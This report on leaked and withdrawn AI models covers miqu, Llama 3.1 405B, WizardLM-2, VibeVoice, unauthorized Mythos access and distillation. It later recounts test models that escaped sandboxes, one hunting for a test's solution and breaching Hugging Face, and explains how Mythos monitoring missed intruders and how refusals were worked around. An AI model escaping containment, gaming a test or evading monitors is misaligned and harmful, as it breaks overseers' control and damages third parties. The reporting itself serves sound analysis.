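In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of AI. It lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The White House explained the details to companies on August 4. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that the review covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and exempts open-weight models from US companies.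 Submitting a model is voluntary, though industry executives thought refusing would be risky. The White House has no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

The exemption followed industry lobbying. In July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others had signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights, saying such restrictions would drive users to Chinese models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The administration's support has limits. Its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security left out open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*), although the omission doesn't restrict anyone. Xinhua reported that exempt models could still face review later if their abilities jumped.

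The government therefore tests closed models, whose developers can still monitor users and withdraw access, but not open models, which nobody can recall. This is easier to defend if open models lag well behind closed ones, because they then add fewer new dangers. A leak would undermine the arrangement, since a closed model's weights could reach the public before the government had tested the model.

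Congress or a future administration could set stricter rules, but publication is hard to control by law. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can help only if they apply at the right points. Requiring a licence before publication could also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends including free-speech protections in any licensing scheme regardless.

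## Mistral's "miqu", 2024: a model leaked through a customer

In January 2024, an employee of a business customer leaked a model made by the French company Mistral, whereas LLaMA had leaked through Meta's programme for researchers. The Mistral model spread under the name "miqu", and Mistral made no visible attempt to have it taken down. Hobbyists soon built on it, largely for fiction and role-play. There appears to be no public record of a specific harm tied to it.

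### Four days in January

Around January 28, a user named "Miqu Dev" uploaded the files to a large model-sharing website. The same day, according to VentureBeat, someone, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan. The upload page didn't credit Mistral, but it gave a prompt format (the arrangement of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply) that matched Mistral's.

Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, then the company's best model and available only as a hosted service. The resemblance could mean that miqu was an older relative of Mistral Medium, but an unrelated model trained on Mistral Medium's answers would also write like it, just as Vicuna wrote like ChatGPT.

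Some people suspected a publicity stunt. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* links this theory to Mistral's initial release of its latest open model, Mixtral, as a torrent.

In a January 31 post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, he wrote, to start working quickly with a few customers. The main training finished on the day the company released Mistral 7B, its first open model.

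Mistral 7B came out in late September 2023, so the model was about four months old when it leaked. Meta had published Llama 2 on July 18, so the retraining took at most ten weeks. "Retrained" probably means that Mistral continued Llama 2's original training on a large amount of new text, which changes a model more than ordinary fine-tuning.

Mensch did not say that the model was Mistral Medium. XAGI Labs' *Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint*, a digest of hobbyists' chats, claimed more than he had. In a forum thread that included Brcht, another user pointed out that Mensch had confirmed only a retrained Llama 2 and thought the post sounded a bit like damage control. The two models may well have shared training data, but his statement doesn't establish that one was an early version of the other.

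### Why a customer had the weights

Mensch didn't explain why a customer had the weights, but companies with sensitive data often want to run a model on their own computers, which requires a copy of the weights. He also wrote that Mistral had distributed the old model "quite openly", which suggests several companies held it.

When a company receives the file, every employee who can reach it could leak it. With the same one in a thousand chance per person as in the LLaMA example, five customers with 40 such employees each would have an 18% chance of at least one leak. Counting each company as one person would give 0.5%. David Lindner, a corporate security chief, reasoned similarly about unauthorized use of an Anthropic model in 2026. He told Fortune (2026) that access for 40 companies probably meant access for thousands of people.

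A supplier has some advantages over a developer that shares a model with academics, because it has a contract with the customer and can threaten to end the relationship. But these put pressure on the company, and an individual employee may still leak the file for their own reasons. Mensch named neither the employee nor the customer, and nobody appears to have publicly identified either since.

### What the watermark could do

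Mensch didn't explain how Mistral's watermark worked. A mark shared by every customer's copy could show only that the file came from Mistral, while a mark unique to each copy could also show which customer had leaked it.

One way to make such a mark is to change every weight by a tiny amount ε, up or down, following a secret random pattern that is different for each customer. To check a leaked copy, the developer compares its weights W′ with the original weights W and calculates

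(1/n) Σ sᵢ(W′ᵢ − Wᵢ)

where n is the number of weights and sᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on the direction in which the pattern moved weight i. With the right customer's pattern, the result is close to ε. With any other, it is close to zero. Quantization adds rounding errors, but they mostly cancel out in the average. With a million weights and typical errors of 0.01, the average would be off by only about 0.00001, so a mark of 0.0001 would still stand out. Mistral may have used a different method, but this example shows how a mark can survive compression.

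Mensch knew that the leaker worked for a customer. A mark specific to that customer would explain how he knew, but the employee could also have confessed. Such a mark would identify only the company, and finding the person would take the company's own records of who had copied the file.

The watermark couldn't stop anyone from running or altering the model. It also couldn't report back to Mistral, because weights are only numbers. Toxuin, in *Mistral CEO confirms ‘leak’ of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*, a discussion among people who run models at home, noted that the program running a model could send out data, but the model itself could not. A watermark can deter a leak if employees know about it and expect the company to act on it, but it evidently didn't deter this one.

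### Tracing the model to Llama 2

Researchers later checked part of Mensch's account without using the watermark. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) introduces a way to tell from two models' weights whether they were trained separately.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units whose order is arbitrary. If someone swaps two units along with their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, so unit 17 in one has no reason to resemble unit 17 in the other. In a model and its derivative, the two usually still resemble each other. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how well the pairing preserves their order:

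r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, and π(i) is the position of unit i's partner. If every unit's partner is in the same position, all the differences are zero and r is 1. For unrelated models, r is usually close to 0, and the researchers can calculate the probability of getting a higher value by chance.

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with Llama 2's design, which make 210 pairs, and it identified all 69 related pairs. It even worked on a mathematics model built by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. They also applied their tests to miqu and confirmed that it derives from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

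This supports what Mensch said about the model's origin, but it can't help identify the leaker, because every customer's copy had the same ancestry. The test works only if nobody has shuffled the units, so the researchers built a second one that lines them up again first. The second test can compare models of different designs, but it doesn't give exact probabilities as the first does.

### Attribution instead of a takedown

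Mensch responded on the upload page, writing only that the poster "might consider attribution". He didn't demand that the poster remove the model. The files were still online when VentureBeat published its report. The Decoder saw no sign that Mistral planned to have them removed and didn't know whether an official release would follow. Mistral does not appear to have made one, so people who build on miqu do so without a licence, though the company appears to tolerate it.

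Anlatan and Meta had both sent takedown notices, and Mistral's business helps explain why it responded differently. Willison recounts that in December 2023 Mistral posted a link to an 87 GB torrent of Mixtral without explanation, and three days later announced that anyone could use it under a permissive licence. The free models attracted attention, and Mistral could sell access to a better one, Mistral Medium, which it kept closed and offered through its own paid platform. The leak of an old model also attracted attention, and Mensch used it to promote the next one, ending his post with "stay tuned!"

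A takedown notice would also have achieved little, as Anlatan and Meta had found with theirs, and it would have made Mistral look inconsistent, since the company had made its name by giving away weights. But miqu was good enough to compete with Mistral's paid service, so the leak may have lost the company some sales. Mistral's mild response to the leak of an outdated model is weak evidence of how it would have responded to a leak of Mistral Medium.

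### Rebuilding a compressed model

Only quantized files leaked. Most tools for fine-tuning and merging expect 16-bit weights, so someone converted the files back to 16-bit. The converted copy was available by January 31, within about three days of the upload.

The conversion restores the format but not the lost detail. In the earlier example, 4-bit quantization turned a weight of 0.31 into 0.30. A reconstruction stores that 0.30 in 16 bits, so the file grows from about 44 GB at 5 bits per weight to 140 GB without becoming any more accurate. If m is the largest weight in a block and b the number of bits, simple rounding can be off by up to

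m / (2(2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1))

which is about 7% of m at 4 bits and 3% at 5 bits.

Derivatives lost a little more precision when people compressed them again to fit on home computers. Suppose a format with steps of 0.1 rounds a weight of 0.34 to 0.3, and a second format with steps of 0.13 then rounds that to 0.26. Rounding the original weight directly to the second format would have given 0.39, which is closer to 0.34.

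The total loss of quality was probably small, judging by the LLaMA measurements, and further training could have repaired some of it. Nobody outside Mistral and its customers could measure it, because that would require the original weights. The quality of the derivatives suggests the loss didn't matter much in practice.

### Fine-tunes, enlarged merges and their scores

Fine-tunes and merges seem to have followed in early February. By May 28, one hobbyist's writing test included at least nine derivatives of miqu, four of them with more than 100 billion parameters.

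Developers had enlarged these four models by stacking copies of layers. The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, and repeating some of them to reach about 140 brings the total to roughly 120 billion parameters. The repeated layers contain no new knowledge, but they process the text again. Some developers used only miqu's own layers, and at least one mixed in layers from another model. The larger models need about 70% more memory.

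In early tests, miqu looked very strong for a free model. XAGI Labs reports that it scored 74 on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, about five points above the best result Touvron and colleagues had reported for LLaMA a year before. It scored 84.5 on EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model judges the strength of various emotions felt by characters in a dialogue. A fine-tuned version soon reached 85.09, ahead of some versions of GPT-4.

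The Decoder reported that miqu equalled or beat Mixtral in most of the first tests and beat Mistral Medium in some. Hobbyists ran these tests in the first days after the leak, and a model that recognizes emotions well may still be poor at programming or mathematics. Some users found miqu weaker than Mistral Medium on harder problems. The scores explain why people wanted to build on miqu in early 2024, when GPT-4 was still the leading model.

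### What is known about its refusals

Nobody appears to have published a refusal rate for miqu, either from before the leak, when only Mistral and its customers had it, or from afterwards. The evidence consists of users' impressions and one informal test.

Toxuin thought the model had some safety training but wouldn't refuse anything outright. It sometimes added a note that a request might be illegal, then answered it well anyway. The hobbyist who ran the writing test did get refusals and sometimes had to work around them. Both descriptions fit a model with light safety training, and the two people probably asked for different things.

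Mistral probably added any refusals itself, because its retraining most likely started from the base version of Llama 2, which Meta hadn't trained to refuse. Mistral's other models from that period had few safeguards. *Mistral 7B* (2023), the company's paper on its first open model, calls the version that follows instructions "a simple and preliminary demonstration" trained on public data. 404 Media reported that Mistral released this model without a warning that it had no moderation mechanisms, then added one afterward. Much later, SpeechMap, a project that tests which requests models will answer, ranked Mistral first among AI companies for low censorship, though that result concerns newer models.

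The writing test is the best available comparison of miqu and its derivatives. One person graded the answers to 24 questions, half of them ordinary and half on sexual, violent or illegal subjects. The maximum total score was 156.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Sensitive questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| miqu as leaked | 41 | 33 | 74 |
| Fine-tune trained on preferred answers | 39 | 31 | 70 |
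| miqu enlarged to 120 billion parameters | 41 | 50 | 91 |
| miqu enlarged to 103 billion parameters | 45 | 46 | 91 |
| 70-billion-parameter version for fiction | 46 | 47 | 93 |

The 120-billion-parameter version scored no better than miqu on the ordinary questions, so its entire gain of 17 points came from the sensitive ones. The tester noticed that it had "somehow" become less likely to refuse. Stacking layers isn't meant to reduce refusals, so this may have been a side effect. The fine-tune trained on preferred answers refused more often than miqu did.

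The scores mix willingness with writing quality, because the tester gave a model more chances when it refused, so they don't measure refusal alone. The models also ran at different levels of compression, and twenty-four questions and one judge are too few to make small differences meaningful. Still, the test suggests that miqu, unlike LLaMA, had some tendency to refuse, and that some alterations weakened it while others didn't.

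### Role-play and the search for harm

The writing test was meant to find an "uncensored creative writing assistant", and many of miqu's derivatives were made for that use. Their makers wanted models that could sustain a long story or play a character without stopping to lecture the user. The tester praised the fiction version for its humour. Much of this use is harmless. Some of it is sexual role-play between invented adults, which raises the same disagreement as the LLaMA chatbot Allie did.

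Some people use downloadable models for sexual role-play about children. In March 2025 the security company UpGuard (2025) looked at about 400 llama.cpp servers that people had left open to the internet. It could read users' messages on 117 of them, and three of these were running long erotic role-plays. UpGuard followed two of these three for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios. Five of the scenarios contained sexual content about fictional children aged 7 to 12.

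None of the three servers was running a model with miqu in its name. A model's name doesn't always show every model it was derived from, so a distant connection is possible, but UpGuard's findings include no evidence of one. UpGuard saw these messages only because the owners had set up their servers carelessly.

No court case or investigation appears to involve miqu either. Anyone who did misuse it would probably have found a substitute before long without it. Hobbyists already had a 120-billion-parameter merge of Llama 2 derivatives from late 2023, which scored 78 in the writing test, slightly above miqu. In March 2024 the Canadian company Cohere published Command R, which was half miqu's size and scored 94, higher than the best of miqu's derivatives. By that one tester's judgement, the leak put writers of uncensored fiction about six weeks ahead.

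## Early and withdrawn releases: Llama 3.1 405B, WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice

Mistral made no visible attempt to get miqu back, but Microsoft withdrew two models that its own researchers had published: the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and the speech model VibeVoice in September 2025. Copies of both stayed in circulation. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest language model of 2024, leaked about a day early, and Meta went ahead with the release, as Stability AI had done with SDXL 0.9.

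### Llama 3.1 405B, a day early

Meta released Llama 3.1 on July 23, 2024, but people on 4chan were already sharing its 405-billion-parameter version the day before. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that it had "accidentally" leaked from a Hugging Face repository. Reddit users said the repository had been visible two days earlier, according to *Llama 3.1* (2024) from AINews, a newsletter that uses an AI model to summarize online discussions. Someone preparing the launch may have made the page public too soon. Meta does not appear to have explained the leak, and some users suspected a marketing stunt, as others had with miqu.

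Other users doubted that the file was real. Its size was about right, since 405 billion parameters at 16 bits take up 810 GB and the download was about 820 GB. A forger could have matched the size, but a day later anyone could compare the file with Meta's own.

The leaked file was the base model, so it contained no trained refusals. Some of the Reddit users wanted it for that reason and didn't plan to wait for the official release. Meta published both the base model and a safety-trained version the next day. The blogger thezvi, in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, approved of including the base model, because people who hold the weights can get around the safety training anyway. The leak bypassed only the form on the official page, Meta's *Llama-3.1-405B* (2024), which asks users to share their contact details and accept a licence.

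The size of the file used up much of the head start. At 100 megabits per second, a good home connection, the download takes

820 × 10⁹ × 8 ÷ 10⁸ = 65,600 seconds

or about 18 hours. Someone who started a full day before the release would have had the model to themselves for about six hours.

They would also have needed hardware that could run the model. At 16 bits, the weights need eleven 80 GB data-centre GPUs. One user planned to compress them to 4 bits and use seven 24 GB gaming cards, but the compressed model takes up about 203 GB and the cards hold 168 GB, so part of it would have had to sit in slower memory. Others suggested renting a server with a very large main memory for $200 to $250 a month and expected one or two tokens per second. At that speed, a 100-word answer takes one to two minutes. On release day, Willison (2024) noted in *Introducing Llama 3.1* that Meta had made an 8-bit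 version that fits on one data-centre server.

This barrier lasted less than five months. In December Meta published a 70-billion-parameter model that it said performed about as well as the 405B model, and Willison ran it on a laptop.

There appears to be no public record of harm tied to the leaked copy. thezvi expected people to use Llama models for spam and phishing, but doubted that they would pay to run the largest one for slightly better text. Even if someone did, the leak gave them a head start of only a few hours, so it could account for little of the harm.

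### WizardLM-2 and the missed test

A team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2 in mid-April 2024 and withdrew it within hours. Microsoft AI's model card, *WizardLM-2 8x22B*, describes the largest version as a 141-billion-parameter model based on Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral had released the week before. Accounts differ on whether the team published WizardLM-2 on a Monday or a Tuesday. Both may be right, because the card links to an Internet Archive copy of the announcement, saved at 22:12 UTC on Monday, April 15, when it was already Tuesday morning in Beijing.

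On April 16 the team apologized on Twitter. It wrote that it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new release process, so it had "accidentally missed" the required toxicity testing. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces the statement, in which the team also said it was completing the test quickly. Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing* reports that the team promised to release the model again afterwards. Microsoft does not appear to have done so.

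The lapse may have been larger than the apology suggests. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes a report by The Information, in which an employee said Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication. The board tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content. Either the team published without the board's approval, or the board approved a model that nobody had tested for toxicity.

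Several people had downloaded the model before Microsoft removed it, and they soon put copies back online. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that the model "effectively can never be removed from the internet". Microsoft declined to comment. The largest version takes up 282 GB at 16 bits, which would take about six hours to download on the home connection described above. A rented server is much faster, and only one person had to finish the download for the model to be reposted.

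Microsoft also had little legal recourse. When Meta filed takedown requests for the first LLaMA in 2023, it could claim that people were sharing the model without permission. But the WizardLM-2 team had published its model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute the work. The owner can't revoke that licence from people who follow its terms. Microsoft might have argued that the researchers had no authority to grant it, but there is no sign that it did.

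People could use the model without downloading it through OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers. OctoAI had launched WizardLM-2 just before the withdrawal and kept it running as an "experimental" model.

OctoAI also had the testing company Vijil run a toxicity test, which the team had missed. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* covers 9,900 prompts: 2,850 passages to continue, 50 adversarial attacks, and 1,000 prompts in each of seven categories, such as insults, threats and sexually explicit text. A separate model judged whether each response was toxic. The published pass rates for each category give these totals.

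| Model | Toxic responses out of 9,900 | Average pass rate across the nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B (base model) | 949 | 89.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 136 | 98.5% |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 112 | 98.3% |

WizardLM-2 gave about an eighth as many toxic responses as the base model that Mistral had already published. It did about as well as Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older Mistral model trained to follow instructions. The older model's category results average 98.5%, which doesn't match the 92.93% score that OctoAI gives it. The lower figure makes WizardLM-2 look clearly better.

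WizardLM-2 scored lowest on adversarial attacks, at 96%, or two failures in only 50 prompts. OctoAI was selling access to the model, so it had an interest in a good result. The test also measured offensive language, not whether a model will help with fraud or malware. Still, the Reddit users who wanted WizardLM-2 because they presumed it was toxic were probably disappointed. No public record appears to tie a harmful act to the model.

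### VibeVoice

VibeVoice turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers, and it can imitate a voice from a sample. Microsoft published it on August 25, 2025. In a notice dated September 5, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code.

The notice doesn't describe these uses, which could have ranged from fraud with a cloned voice to jokes that embarrassed the company. A developer's admission that misuse took place is better evidence than a prediction, but nobody can judge how serious the misuse was without knowing what was done or who was harmed.

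Microsoft mentions only code in the notice, but users who had made a backup by September 4 recorded that it had taken down models as well. Microsoft may have first intended the withdrawal to be temporary. In a version of the notice from early December, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had disabled the project's page "until we are confident" about it. In the later version, the company says only that it removed the code.

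VibeVoice had been public for about ten days by then, under the MIT licence, which is as permissive as WizardLM-2's. Users put the weights back online with the original model card, in which Microsoft Research describes three safeguards. VibeVoice adds a spoken disclaimer, "This segment was generated by AI", to every file it produces. It also adds an inaudible watermark that third parties can use to verify that a recording came from VibeVoice. Microsoft also logged requests as hashes (short codes calculated from the text) to look for patterns of abuse.

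The log doesn't cover private copies, which may or may not keep the disclaimer and the watermark. If the accompanying program adds them, a user can skip that step, as with Stable Diffusion's watermark. If the weights produce them, they are harder to remove, although a user may still be able to cut a spoken disclaimer out of the finished audio.

At least one copy of the program probably kept whatever protection the code contained. The developer vibingvoice included the withdrawn code in an add-on for a popular AI interface, and writes in *Embedded VibeVoice* that the only change was to how the files refer to one another. But nobody appears to have published a test of whether audio from the copies still carries the disclaimer or the watermark. After Microsoft stopped distributing the original, other users added tools for fine-tuning VibeVoice on new voices.

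On December 3 Microsoft released a smaller, faster model, VibeVoice-Realtime. Its voices come already converted into numbers, partly "to mitigate deepfake risks", so a user can pick one from Microsoft's list but can't simply supply a recording of someone else. Anyone who wants a custom voice has to ask the company. This restriction is a better safeguard than a request log because it comes with the download, though a skilled user might find a way around it. It doesn't affect the older model, which people can still use.

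### What a withdrawal can still do

A developer who wants to recall a published model has to get rid of every copy. Suppose 20 people have put copies online and the developer has a 90% chance of getting each one deleted, independently of the rest. The chance that all 20 disappear is

0.9²⁰ = 0.12

so there is an 88% chance that at least one survives, and people can make any number of new copies from it. This leaves out the copies on private computers, which the developer can't even count. Jeffrey Ladish, who had predicted a wave of spam after the first LLaMA leak, called releasing Llama 3.1 405B "a decision that can never be undone" (quoted by thezvi). For both of Microsoft's models, that was true within days.

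But withdrawing a model can make it harder to get even when copies remain online, so Bengio and colleagues' point about casual misusers applies here. Most people download a model from its developer. After a withdrawal, they have to find a copy, decide whether to trust the stranger who posted it, and do without the developer's bug fixes. A professional fraudster will make that effort, but a teenager who wants to fake a classmate's voice on a whim might not. The extra effort therefore probably matters more for VibeVoice than for WizardLM-2, which gave people little they couldn't get from Mistral's models.

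Friction also works best while a model is still among the best available. When Llama 3.1 405B came out, it ranked 2nd of the 67 models tracked by the research group Epoch AI, and it now ranks 169th of 248, according to the group's *Llama 3.1-405B*. A person who gives up on a withdrawn model may never come back to it, but they may find a better one to misuse a few months later, so friction mostly delays misuse.

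Withdrawing a model also tells businesses that the company no longer endorses it. A business may build a product on a model from Microsoft's official page because it assumes Microsoft has checked it. Withdrawal also protects the company's rule that teams wait for the safety board, since other teams would have less reason to wait if a team that hadn't could leave its model online. These benefits are the best reason to withdraw a model that has already spread, because they don't depend on how many copies survive.

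Withdrawals also have drawbacks. OctoAI saw a surge of interest in WizardLM-2 after Microsoft pulled it, so the publicity may well have increased use more than the difficulty of finding a copy reduced it, at least for the first few days. Users who move to unofficial copies also stop seeing the developer's warnings. Microsoft reduced this problem with VibeVoice by restoring the project's page with its notice but without the code. Even so, people who installed the add-on got the withdrawn code without having to look for it. No published download counts show whether the withdrawals reduced use of either model.

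Testing before publication avoids this trade-off. For WizardLM-2, it could have been done quickly, since OctoAI published Vijil's test results in the same week the model was withdrawn.

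## Incidents of 2026 in which access or information leaked but weights did not

In several incidents of 2026, outsiders got the use of a model, documents about it or a large number of its answers, but not its weights. These incidents differ from those of WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice, whose files other people already had when Microsoft withdrew them. For example, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) is about people who used a restricted model without permission. There is no sign that they obtained its weights.

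An intruder without the weights can't retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests. If they find wording that gets the model to answer one, the provider can block that wording.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited it to selected organizations through a programme called Project Glasswing. These organizations, which included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and about 40 others, were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, that Mythos could find unknown software flaws with little human help and often turn them into working attacks. In an outside test, Mythos completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. It failed in a simulation of industrial control systems.

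A handful of people gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day it was announced, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models. One of them had permission to use Anthropic's models for contract evaluation work. A data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, had revealed the pattern Anthropic used for the online locations of other models, and the group used it to guess where Mythos was. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces much of Bloomberg's account.

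Ram Varadarajan, who runs a security company, told SiliconANGLE that the breach took only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess" (*Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026). The guess would probably have been useless without the contractor's account. Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but a contractor outside the programme apparently had an account that also worked for Mythos.

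The group used Mythos regularly for at least two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its report on April 21. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. It does not appear to have said when the access ended or what its investigation found.

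Bloomberg's source said the group had built simple websites with Mythos and had not given it any cybersecurity tasks. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the claim of access, but they couldn't show everything the group had done. The group had used the source's contractor account, so the source had a reason to make the episode sound harmless. The source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but this remains unconfirmed.

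### The safeguards on Mythos

Anthropic relied on choosing who could use Mythos and monitoring how they used it. For the monitoring, it used classifiers, small programs that sort activity into categories, to check for three kinds of request.

| Kind of request | Anthropic's example | Treatment in Mythos Preview | Plan for general releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing computer worms | Monitored | Block |
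| High-risk, with some legitimate uses | Developing exploits | Monitored | Block in many or most cases |
| Often legitimate, but open to abuse | Finding vulnerabilities | Monitored | No block announced |

Anthropic didn't block any of these in Mythos because it expected the users to be trusted defenders. An intruder therefore faced fewer restrictions than an ordinary customer would on a later public model with similar abilities. Any refusals Anthropic had trained into the weights still applied.

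The monitors sorted requests by subject, so a request for a simple website would not have stood out. Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests the company learned of the group from Bloomberg, after two weeks of use. It is not public whether the vendor's environment had the same monitors as the rest of the service.

Even so, the monitoring may have deterred misuse. According to the source, the group kept to harmless tasks partly to avoid detection. If that is true, the fear of being caught helped keep them away from the model's most dangerous abilities, and someone running leaked weights at home would not have that fear. Anthropic may also be able to check the source's account if it or the vendor kept logs of the requests.

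### Exposed documents and models that broke out

In March, a default setting in Anthropic's content management system made nearly 3,000 internal documents public, as The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning* explains. The documents described the new model, and before announcing it, Anthropic confirmed that selected customers were testing it. The documents didn't let anyone run the model, but the Mercor breach shows how information can lead to access, since the group needed only a naming pattern and an account that one of its members already had.

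In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, used it to reach the internet, and searched for the test's solution. They got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset and took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

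OpenAI said that its models had "escaped" their sandbox, a closed-off computer for testing, but their weights did not leak. A model can send commands to a distant computer while its weights stay where they are. Anthropic makes this distinction in the Mythos system card. During a test, an earlier version of Mythos got out of a sandbox, emailed the researcher and posted details of its method on public websites. The sandbox was separate from the system that held the weights, and the model did not show that it could reach them.

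In the Hugging Face case, the more plausible source of a weight leak was Hugging Face itself. It stores model files for many developers, including some that aren't public, and an intruder might be able to copy them. The two companies' early accounts, as Axios reported them, don't mention stolen weights. The intrusion still harmed another company, so keeping weights in house prevents only some of the damage a model can do.

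### Distillation

A company can also copy much of what a model does without getting into the systems that hold it, through distillation, which trains a new model (the student) on answers from an existing one (the teacher). Alpaca and Vicuna were small examples.

In the textbook version, the student learns from all the probabilities the teacher gives for the next word. If q(v) is the teacher's probability for word v and p(v) is the student's, training reduces

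−Σ q(v) log p(v)

summed over every possible word. Suppose the teacher gives "boat" 0.7, "ship" 0.2 and "raft" 0.1. The student then learns from a single example that all three would fit. A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the word it picked, say "boat", and the sum shrinks to −log p("boat"). The student has to see many similar sentences before it learns about "ship" and "raft", which is one reason that distilling a hosted model takes so many requests.

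On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

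They said the Chinese companies got around the US companies' restrictions mainly by sending requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from, and by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The Chinese companies also tried to extract the models' written reasoning, which can teach a student model how to work through a problem, not just the answer. None of this required the US models' weights, including Moonshot's alleged training of Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

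Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but that still wouldn't fit the dates they gave. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download from OpenAI. These problems make the claims about which company distilled which model less reliable, but they don't refute the general charge. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Both companies compete with the accused firms, but they can also see the traffic on their own services.

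A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day, calling the accusations groundless and distillation a normal technical and commercial matter (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry added that US companies use distillation too, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms (KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance (The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

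The ministry had responded similarly to an earlier accusation about Kimi K3. According to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a summary of that response by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models but argued that the practice was widespread in both countries. The second point doesn't address the US complaint, which is mainly about evading access restrictions and breaking terms of use. The agencies themselves call distillation a legitimate research technique.

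A provider can defend a hosted model against distillation in ways that are impossible once the weights have leaked. The agencies advise US companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, to share information with cloud companies, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The last measure is risky because a company that wrongly suspects a paying customer will give that customer worse answers.

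Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves. Better detection could slow the training of future distilled models, but it can't remove abilities from one that has finished training. That model has its own weights, which its developer can publish.

### Whether refusals carry over

The White House warned in April that distillation could weaken safety features, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). The warning is a plausible prediction, not a test result. Refusals can carry over, since Vicuna learned some from ChatGPT's answers, but developers can also leave them out, as hobbyists soon did.

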